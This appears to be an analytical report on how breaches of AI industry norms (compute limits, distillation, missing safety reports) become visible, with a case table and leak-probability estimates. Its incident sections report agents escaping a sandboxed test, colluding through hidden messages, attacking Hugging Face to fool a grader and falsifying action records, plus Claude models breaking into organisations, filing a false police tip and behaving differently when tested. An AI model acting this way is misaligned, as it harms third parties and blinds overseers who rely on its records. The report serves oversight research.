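| David Sacks, leading models in general | Roughly 10²⁷ | None given | At least ten times too high for most Claude models of 2026 |

The estimate that held up best relied on information from the developer. Epoch AI based it on Anthropic's remark that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Willison (2025) quotes a correction by the business professor Ethan Mollick, whom Anthropic contacted after he published an article to tell him that the same model was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model.

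Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, revised an estimate of training compute in a reply to backslashN. The original guess was a model that used 650 billion parameters at a time and trained on 120 tokens for each of them, which the counting formula converts to 3.0 × 10²⁶ operations. Nesov now suggests about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations. To fit Anthropic's profit margins, Nesov also now assumes that the company runs its chips less efficiently when serving customers. Both sets of assumptions were reasonable and fitted what the public knew about prices, but the first implies about four times as much compute as the second.

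Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, used his figure in an argument about legislation. He said on 30 November that a proposed threshold was about a hundred times below the level of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's statement, made four days later, also helps Anthropic's case, since the company had been arguing since June for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOPs.

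### What happens to a compute threshold

A norm against training runs above 10²⁶ operations would now miss many of the models it was meant to cover. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above that size, even if it did not limit the speed of its internal research. Epoch AI had worried instead that a fixed threshold would cover more and more models and that governments might have to raise it.

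Nesov replies that "most" doesn't mean all, so Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. Suppose Fable 5 needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations and training methods have since become three times as efficient. Matching it would still take 10²⁶, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. A threshold could therefore still catch the most dangerous models, but it would have to fall as methods improved. But another commenter in the thread concludes that secret projects are easier than planners of international agreements had assumed.

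Even a well-chosen threshold is hard to police from outside. Suppose an honest lab trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and a cheat uses 2 × 10²⁶. Rivals accuse any lab whose estimated total is above 10²⁶. If their errors are as likely to be high as low, and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, Epoch AI's three confidence levels give these results:

| 90 per cent error range | Chance of accusing the honest lab | Chance of accusing the cheat |
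|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 15% | 85% |
| Factor of 10 | 31% | 69% |
| Factor of 31 | 37% | 63% |

Deterrence depends on the gap between the two columns, which shrinks from 70 points to 26. The December correction suggests the real situation is worse, because most of the errors were in the same direction. If estimates were typically twice the true figure, rivals would accuse the honest lab half the time at every confidence level.

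Lowering the limit to 10²⁵ would cover more models, but smaller runs are easier to hide. The 100-megawatt site could finish a run of that size in four days. A limit on a company's total compute would be easier to measure from outside, and Kaplan accepts that total compute still matters a great deal for experiments and for making training data. But companies would want the compute that serves customers exempted, and outsiders can't see how they divide their chips. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July 2026, which the public knows only because the company disclosed it.

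### What a released model gives away

Rivals can test what a model can do within hours of it going on sale. They can also see its price and speed, and can usually estimate when its training data ends. Working out how the developer produced the model's abilities is much harder.

Capability scores can mislead rivals about a model's pretraining. According to figures that 机器之心 reports from Anthropic's essay, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. Most of the difference came from later training. GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining than o3 but scored only 137. A rival who saw only the scores might have accused OpenAI of breaking a limit on pretraining when it released o3, and suspected nothing when it released GPT-4.5.

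Testers can also miss a large change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's pretraining error had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the previous four years. Improvement in capability scores had not sped up nearly as much. Outsiders could not measure the faster decline in error until November, nine months after it began, when OpenAI published the data.

Safeguards that customers encounter are easier to test. A tester can ask for help with a dangerous task in hundreds of different ways. A single useful answer proves that the safeguard can fail, but refusals are weaker evidence that it works. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate on attempts of that kind is below about 1 per cent, but a determined attacker may make thousands of attempts or think of a kind the tester never tried. Models can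 also behave better when they recognise a test. In Anthropic's audits, Fable 5.2 showed more awareness of being tested than three other recent Claude models, which makes its good behaviour in those audits harder to interpret.

Outsiders can learn little about a developer's unreleased models by testing a released one. Nesov guesses that Opus 4.8 may be partly derived from a model in the Mythos line and that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training, but outsiders can't check either guess by asking the models. When Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release, it published a long report on the model, but most rivals could not test it themselves.

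### Distillation leaves a record on the victim's servers

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. To break that rule on a large scale, a company sends a rival's model many questions and trains on the answers. The questions and answers pass through the rival's servers, so the rival has an exact record of them, though not of the training that follows. That is far more evidence than outsiders have of a secret training run.

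In February 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy ordinary customer could reach. The accounts stood out only when Anthropic linked them to one another. It cited shared payment methods, synchronised traffic and internet addresses, and said that details attached to some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and said that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

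OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, it said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used disguised third-party routes to get around its restrictions. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

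These accusations are more specific than most in the industry, but a developer can tell from its server logs only that somebody collected its model's answers, not what they did with them. Companies also query rivals' models to compare them with their own. American developers have also clashed over this ambiguity. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms, while OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard practice. Anthropic could act at once because it controlled the access, but third parties had no logs with which to judge the dispute.

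Examining the suspected copy doesn't always show whether it was copied either. DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT, but it could have picked this up from the many ChatGPT answers on the web. When DeepSeek's researchers published their paper on the R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025, they denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models but acknowledged that their web data contained text those models had written.

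People also disagree about how much distillation helps. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than 1 per cent of the total. That is tiny beside the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, but it isn't negligible for later training. DeepSeek had used about 800,000 examples from R1 to turn small models into capable reasoners. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

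According to the same report, Chinese officials defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique, so it isn't clear that the two sides share a norm. American developers are enforcing their terms of service, mostly by closing accounts, against companies that never agreed to treat copying as wrong. Even among companies that did agree, only the victim would have the evidence at first. The others would have to trust its summary, because sharing the logs would expose customers' data and the victim's detection methods.

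### From most visible to least

Outsiders can most easily see activities that depend on someone else's land, power grid or servers. The order below is a judgement, and the lags are rough estimates.

| Activity | What outsiders can see | Likely lag |
|---|---|---|
| Building a very large data centre | Construction, cooling equipment, permits | None, or months before it opens |
| Weak safeguards on a public model | Dangerous answers that any customer can obtain | Days to weeks after release |
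| Large-scale distillation | Linked accounts and unusual traffic, seen by the victim only | Weeks to months |
| Buying or renting more compute | Company accounts, suppliers' sales | About a quarter |
| Training a public model above a compute limit | Estimates that may be wrong by a factor of ten or more | After release, if ever |
| Moving chips from customers to research | Almost nothing | No reliable limit |
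| Breaking a rule about training methods | Occasional odd behaviour, with many innocent explanations | No reliable limit |
| Using an unreleased model for research | Perhaps faster progress later on | No reliable limit |

A company can also make an activity harder to see. It can rent chips from several cloud firms, so there is no new building to photograph, or buy a rival's outputs from a reseller whose traffic mixes with ordinary customers' traffic.

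## How known breaches came to light

Actual cases give a rough check on which activities outsiders can see. The table lists twelve cases in which a large AI company broke a norm or was accused of breaking one. The lag is the time from the breach to the date when outsiders could know both what had happened and who was responsible.

| Case | Norm | Text public? | Who noticed first, and how others learned | Lag | What rivals did |
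|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tests an early GPT-4 in India, late 2022 | A joint safety board with OpenAI approves new uses first | No | OpenAI staff; a former employee told a newspaper | About 18 months | Nothing known |
| OpenAI gives a safety team less compute than promised, 2023–24 (alleged) | A fifth of the compute it had secured by mid-2023 | Yes | The team; unnamed sources told a magazine | Up to 10 months | Anthropic hired the team's co-leader after he resigned |
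| Labs give the UK no early access to models, 2023–24 (alleged) | Government testers see new models before release | No | Reporters who asked the labs and officials | Unclear | Nothing known |
| Anthropic finishes a set of evaluations three days late, 2024 | Its own Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes | Anthropic, which published the lapse | Not published | Nothing known |
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, March 2025 | Published reports on major new models | Yes | Reporters and researchers who looked for the report | 9 days | Nothing known |
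| Meta enters a special version of Llama 4 in a public ranking, April 2025 | The ranked model is the released one | In part | Researchers who compared the two versions | 1 to 2 days | Nothing known |
| xAI misses its deadline for a final safety framework, May 2025 | Its own promise | Yes | The Midas Project, a watchdog group | A few days | Nothing known |
| xAI releases Grok 4 without a safety report, July 2025 | Published reports on major new models | Yes | Researchers, some of them at rivals | About a week | Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly |
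| OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards, February 2026 (alleged) | Its own safety framework | Yes | The Midas Project, from OpenAI's documents | About 5 days | Nothing known |
| Claude breaks into three organisations during tests, from April 2026 | Test models stay out of other people's systems | No shared text yet | Anthropic, from its own records | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Nothing known |
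| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | The same | No shared text yet | Hugging Face, the victim | 10 days | Anthropic praised the disclosure and searched its own records |
| Claude sends police a false tip, July 2026 | Models don't submit false information to authorities | No shared text yet | Anthropic, which told the police | About 12 weeks | Nothing known |

The New York Times, Fortune and Politico reported the first three cases in 2024. Microsoft initially denied the account of its Indian test and later confirmed it.

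### Missing documents

Outsiders notice a missing document faster than other breaches, because both the promise and the model's release are public. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. It had promised the White House in 2023 to publish such reports for significant new models. TechCrunch reported the missing card on 3 April. Google replied that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published a short one on 16 April, 22 days after the release. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its commitments.

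Everyone agreed on the facts but not on whether an "experimental" model that paying subscribers could already use counted as released. OpenAI made a similar argument that April, when it published no safety report for GPT-4.1 and said the model wasn't a frontier model. Detection takes days in such cases, but the company can still deny that it broke a norm.

xAI had less of an excuse. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised the final version within three months. The Midas Project, which tracks what AI companies have promised, pointed out in May that the deadline had passed. xAI published the framework in August, together with the missing report on Grok 4.

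In February 2026, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53, which makes developers follow the frameworks they publish. The allegation came from a close reading of OpenAI's framework and its report on GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for a model with this rating, and that the report showed OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, and that it had no evidence that it could. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project needed no leak or inspection to make its case, but it relied on OpenAI's rating of its own model. If OpenAI had rated the model lower, the two documents would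 have been consistent.

### The promise to the British government

At the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a "landmark agreement" with AI companies on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". According to the government's press release, companies and governments would collaborate on testing the next generation of models before and after deployment. Neither side published the text of an agreement.

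Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading labs had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute access to models before release, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

There are at least two reasonable readings of this. The companies may have made a verbal promise and then broken it, which would explain why those Politico asked didn't simply deny having made one. Or they may have agreed to a general statement without details at a summit session, and Sunak described it too generously. The labs defected only if the first reading is right. Otherwise the accusation was a false alarm, even though their conduct was the same. More monitoring couldn't have settled which reading is correct, because everybody already knew roughly which companies had given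 access.

Rivals also could not easily complain, since several were in the same position. The practice improved without anyone resolving the dispute. Anthropic gave the institute early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and OpenAI did the same with o1 later that year.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best-documented case is also the most serious. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models worked as agents, meaning that they carried out long tasks on their own. Some of them got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. They were looking for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates:

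| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board; they decide the test needn't stop |
| 5 to 7 July | After a second alert, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, repairs it and resumes testing |
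| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its data are affected |
| 19 July | A third alert at OpenAI starts a wider investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

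OpenAI's staff saw the first signs of trouble, but Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim three days before discovering that its own agents were the attackers.

The alert of 19 July came from one of OpenAI's monitoring tools, which had detected agents tampering with the company's own systems. The technical report treats this activity as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that its own evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face might well have traced the attack to OpenAI without help, though probably more slowly.

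The attack became public within five days and its source within ten, which is fast compared with the other cases in the table. The warnings OpenAI missed took longer to come out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted that the technical report of 26 August disclosed the June alert, 60 days after it sounded. The victim could not see those warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), even the leaders responsible for the response in early July didn't know about the message board or grasp its significance, although a team at the company had seen it in use in May.

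In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and that Hugging Face had detected and stopped it on its own side. Both statements are accurate, but they would have led a rival to think OpenAI's monitoring worked better than it did.

### What the outside investigation added

OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work at its offices for six days in all. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. It found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. These agents' main motive was to learn how to fool the program that scored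 the test, rather than to steal the test's answers.

Agents had falsified records of actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but could not rule out having missed subtler ones. Most of the evidence about what happens inside an AI company consists of such records, so models that can alter them make the evidence less reliable for everyone, including the company.

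The investigation could not show whether OpenAI ought to have noticed sooner. OpenAI set the review period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the observations of late May. The investigation also did not cover OpenAI's own detection, investigation and response. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from what they flag, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment. They could not run the main model themselves, and there was so much data that they had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read it. They say they might not have noticed if it had lied to them.

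Rivals therefore have outside evidence of how the agents behaved, but they must rely mainly on OpenAI's own account to judge how vigilant the company was. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, in which investigators could interview staff and rerun the models involved.

### Three break-ins that nobody had noticed

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, across six of 141,006 test runs, Claude had reached the internet and entered the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that ran the tests, had misunderstood each other about whether the test machines were online, and Claude was told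 in its instructions that they weren't.

Anthropic had found all three incidents by 24 July. On 27 July it told the victims it could reach, and on 30 July it published. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything. In one incident, Claude had put a malicious package on a public software registry. The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but nobody traced it to Anthropic until Anthropic searched its own files.

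The records had been available since April, but without OpenAI's disclosure, these break-ins might have stayed unknown for much longer, perhaps permanently. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search of 481 million transcripts later brought the count to four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner.

Anthropic also came to judge the events more harshly. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed about where they were. In September it reported an experiment in which it edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of harm. Other developers who had settled their view in July would have been relying on the milder assessment.

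### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the message was marked as spam in the site's records and that nobody forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and they had to go back through their records to find it.

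Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the police were angry that Anthropic had not told them about the tip for months. The delay is usually given as about two months, but going by the dates it was 81 days, which is closer to three.

Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes this kind of behaviour and several others, such as getting around a fee or an access restriction to reach data. Some cases involved federal, state and local government websites. The company judged the real-world impact minimal, and said it had briefed the White House and notified each agency. It left the organisations unnamed, partly at their request. This protects them but also prevents outsiders from asking most of the victims whether the account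 is complete. Outsiders could ask the police in this case, because the police issued their own statement.

The harm was trivial, but the case matters for detection because the defences worked without giving the victim any useful information. A spam filter can discard a false tip without anyone learning that an AI company's model wrote it.

### What the model did and what the company owed

No employee ordered any of the 2026 acts, so calling them defection by the company would be an exaggeration. But a company can still fail to contain its models, notice what they have done, or tell those affected, and these are the failures peers would have reason to punish.

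Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it told Hugging Face the day it made the link and the public a day later. It was much slower to notice the problem, with one observation and two alerts before the attack. Anthropic also reported its break-ins within days of finding them, but it had held the evidence for about three months without looking. In Philadelphia, the 81 days include both the time Anthropic took to find the message and the time it took to tell the police. A delay that long could mean that a company monitored carelessly but called as soon as it found the message, or that it found the message within a day and concealed it. The victim's experience is the same in both cases, and usually only the company's own records can be used to distinguish them.

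There was also no shared text to apply, because every act described here took place before the White House Accord, which includes a provision on break-ins, came on 29 September.

### Whether anyone punished them

The heaviest response so far has come from the European Commission. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office was looking into both OpenAI and Anthropic. By December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. The Commission says only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies. Lawyers disagree about whether it has jurisdiction, because the AI Act exempts research and the incidents happened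 during testing. One theory is that the incidents show a failure to assess risk during internal research.

There is little sign that peers punish breaches. Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing its report and urged other labs to search their own records. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the company that was attacked, praised OpenAI's cooperation. Two months later OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Accord, so their peers had evidently not shut them out.

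The clearest rebuke in the table concerns Grok 4. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called its failure to publish a safety report reckless, though he admitted that other labs' practices also had problems. Both spoke for themselves, and neither employer is known to have withdrawn any cooperation from xAI. The company published the report about five weeks later, but it is unclear whether the criticism influenced this. Anthropic did cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025, but that was over Anthropic's commercial terms.

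Rivals may have been lenient because they suspected they had the same problem, and Anthropic found within three days that it did. Leniency also makes sense when the company has reported itself, since punishing disclosure would discourage companies from reporting incidents. The European investigations may discourage them anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic are being investigated after they looked for incidents and published what they found, while a developer that never searched its test records would have had nothing to report and would not be investigated.

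### What a list of caught breaches leaves out

The table doesn't show what share of breaches are detected, because it includes only those that came to light. Its twelve cases could be 80 per cent of a true total of 15, or 5 per cent of 240. It also over-represents companies that make promises and publish documents, since a developer that never promised a safety framework can't miss a deadline for publishing one. No Chinese developer appears in the table, though American companies have accused several of distillation.

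The lags are also biased, because a table compiled in December 2026 can't include breaches that hadn't surfaced by then. The cases from 2022 and 2023 took up to 18 months to come out and none from 2025 or 2026 took more than about four, but this may not mean that breaches now surface sooner. If half of all breaches came out after one month and half after three years, the true average lag would be 18.5 months, but an observer looking at the past year's breaches would see only the quick ones and put the average at one month.

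The reactions of four victims are known: Hugging Face, the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July, and the Philadelphia police. Only Hugging Face noticed the breach on its own. With so few cases, the true share of victims who notice could be anywhere from about 1 per cent to 80 per cent, so it would be rash to rely on victims to detect breaches.

A search of all the records, including cases that never caused trouble, can produce a rate. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about one in 23,500. That rate covers only one kind of behavior by one company's models in one kind of test, and it depends on how well the search worked. Nobody has a comparable figure for managers' decisions, such as skipping a safeguard or starting a training run early, because there is no archive of those decisions to search.

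How breaches came to light differed sharply by type. Outsiders found all five that involved a public document or a public model, each within about nine days. In the five cases where outsiders had noticed nothing they could trace to a developer, staff disclosed two of the breaches and the company itself disclosed three.

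## Leaks, whistleblowers and people who change employer

If a breach leaves no trace that outsiders can find, the developer's own staff are the people most likely to reveal it. They can leak it to a journalist, report it to a regulator or a manager, or tell a rival that hires them. Every rival can read a newspaper story on the day it appears, but a new recruit's account reaches only the rival that hired them, and a report to a regulator may never reach any rival.

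### How long a secret lasts

If n people know about a breach and each independently has the same chance p of revealing it in a year, the chance that it comes out within the year is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the formula Stigler used for secret discounts. A p of 0.5 per cent seems a reasonable guess for AI staff, but the best-known estimates are much lower.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, studied three secrets that insiders exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50 per cent chance of coming out by the time it did. From this and the number of people and years involved, he estimated p, the chance that any one insider would leak the secret in a given year, at about 4 in a million to 245 in a million.

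| People who know | Revealed within a quarter (p = 0.5%) | Revealed within a year (p = 0.5%) | Average wait (p = 0.5%) | Revealed within a year at Grimes's highest p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71% | 99% | 10 weeks | 22% |
| 200 | 22% | 63% | 1 year | 5% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 9.5% | 10 years | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 2.5% | 40 years | 0.1% |

With 200 insiders, the quarterly figure is about the 22 per cent needed to deter Lab A in the first deterrence example, but with 20 insiders it is far too low.

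Grimes deliberately kept his estimates low by counting everybody who might have known, including all 30,000 staff of the National Security Agency. For the FBI he counted 500 laboratory staff. If only the 28 specialists in hair analysis had known, the same method would give an estimate of about 0.4 per cent. But all three secrets came out, and Grimes accepts that this could bias his estimates upwards. So 0.5 per cent is plausible for people who understand what they are seeing, but much too high for all staff.

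Grimes concludes that secrets probably last more because few people know them than because those people are unusually discreet. A company can limit how many people know by splitting up the work. Lab A's engineers may schedule the extra 40 million chip-hours believing that the jobs are customer traffic, as labelled, so that only the five people who chose the label know about the breach.

AI agents further reduce the number of people who could leak. If thirty engineers know about a project, the chance that one of them reveals it within a year is 14 per cent. If agents do most of the work and only five engineers remain, the chance is 2.5 per cent. Agents leave records, but these reveal a breach only if somebody reads them. An agent might also report a breach itself. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed the media or the police about serious wrongdoing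 when its instructions urged it to take initiative. A company with something to hide could deny its agents access to email.

The formula's assumption of independence matters too. If each person at half of all companies has a 1 per cent chance of talking each year and nobody at the other half ever talks, the average is still 0.5 per cent, but the chance that a secret shared by 200 people at a company comes out within a year falls from 63 to 43 per cent.

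The formula's treatment of timing is another weak point. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, calls the process "memoryless", meaning an insider who has kept quiet for five years is as likely to talk tomorrow as one who learned the secret last week. But whistleblowers seem to act early or not at all. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) took a random sample from lists of notable whistleblowers, with cases dating from 1978 to 2020, and found that at least 67 per cent first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. A secret that survives its first year may therefore be safer than the formula implies, at least until new people learn of it.

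Early reporting didn't always lead to early exposure. Half of the first reports went to somebody inside the organisation, while at least 83 per cent of the final ones went to somebody outside. Continuous wrongdoing with a known end date lasted a median of three years. The sample includes only people who succeeded in exposing something, so secrets in general probably last longer.

### Leaks to the press

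A press leak has an advantage over a private warning because all the rivals see the same story and know that the others have seen it. If Lab B's friend had told a newspaper about Lab A's overrun, Lab B wouldn't have had to persuade anyone that the accusation existed.

A developer that read a news story based on a leak from a rival would still have to decide whether to believe it. Readers can't question an anonymous source, and a second source may be repeating what the first one said. Editors check what they can, but the accused company holds most of the documents and can deny the story, as Microsoft at first did over its Indian test of GPT-4.

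News of a simple event can leak very quickly. OpenAI fired three safety researchers on 1 October 2026, and the story was out the same day. Sources told The Wall Street Journal that the three had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

The reason for the firings was much harder to establish. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with speaking out. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job.

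The other two also dispute OpenAI's account. Jasmine Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a Fortune commentary by Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch (2026). Mikita Balesni, who had been arranging a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning understandable, says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

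The leak revealed the firings within hours, but it couldn't settle whether OpenAI was enforcing an ordinary security rule, as it says, or punishing people for helping outsiders check on it, as the researchers say. If the researchers are right, the firings would themselves give rivals a reason to doubt OpenAI's promises. Compliance with many AI norms depends on similar questions of motive and judgement.

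### Why staff keep quiet

*Suspicious conspiracy theories* quotes the philosopher Charles Pigden, who argues that we should expect insiders to expose a secret when they have little to lose and a lot to gain by talking. AI staff are mostly in the opposite position, because they have large shareholdings to lose and usually nobody pays them to report a breach.

In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk. After the press coverage, OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce the clause.

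In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. They asked companies to stop banning criticism, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

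Even without such an exit agreement, staff have duties of confidentiality and can lose their jobs. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI can dismiss most of its employees at any time, and that they could then lose lucrative future payouts. It is also hard to prove that a dismissal was retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies.

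Colleagues will draw their own conclusions from cases like these, whatever the real reasons were. The three researchers fired in October wrote that they feared people at the company would become less willing to disagree openly. If such reluctance halved p, the chance that a breach known to 200 people became public within a year would fall from 63 to 39 per cent.

Whistleblowers elsewhere often fear retaliation, and with reason. In Beri and Baker's sample, 57 to 67 per cent suffered retaliation and 43 to 57 per cent saw their careers harmed. Only 13 per cent sought anonymity, though this probably understates the true share because famous cases tend to involve a named whistleblower. Nearly all the whistleblowers in the sample seem to have acted at least partly on moral grounds, so insiders with strong convictions may talk even if they expect to suffer for it. AI companies employ many such people,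 particularly on their safety teams, but they may not be the people who schedule training runs.

### Do staff trust the official channels?

The best evidence on this is thin. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a campaign post from 2025, draws on interviews with current and former staff of frontier developers. Many of them didn't know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedure. Another expected that using it would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. The campaigners don't say how many people gave each answer, and people with complaints are probably more willing to talk to campaigners.

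At that time, five of the six companies reviewed had not published their whistleblowing policies. By November 2025, OpenAI had published its policy and Anthropic said it planned to share more soon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). In the companion *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four companies told the institute that they protect anyone who reports a concern in good faith, without requiring certainty. Even a well-written policy may go unused. Transformer points out that OpenAI's channel runs through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the complaint.

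AIWI, a nonprofit that works for stronger protections for AI employees, has been running an anonymous survey with Coventry University about reporting channels and barriers to speaking up. The survey is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI intends to publish a report, which should help show how typical the interviewees were, but staff who fear being identified may avoid the survey too.

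### Reports that the law protects

California's Senate Bill 53 has the most relevant protections in force. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting violations of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

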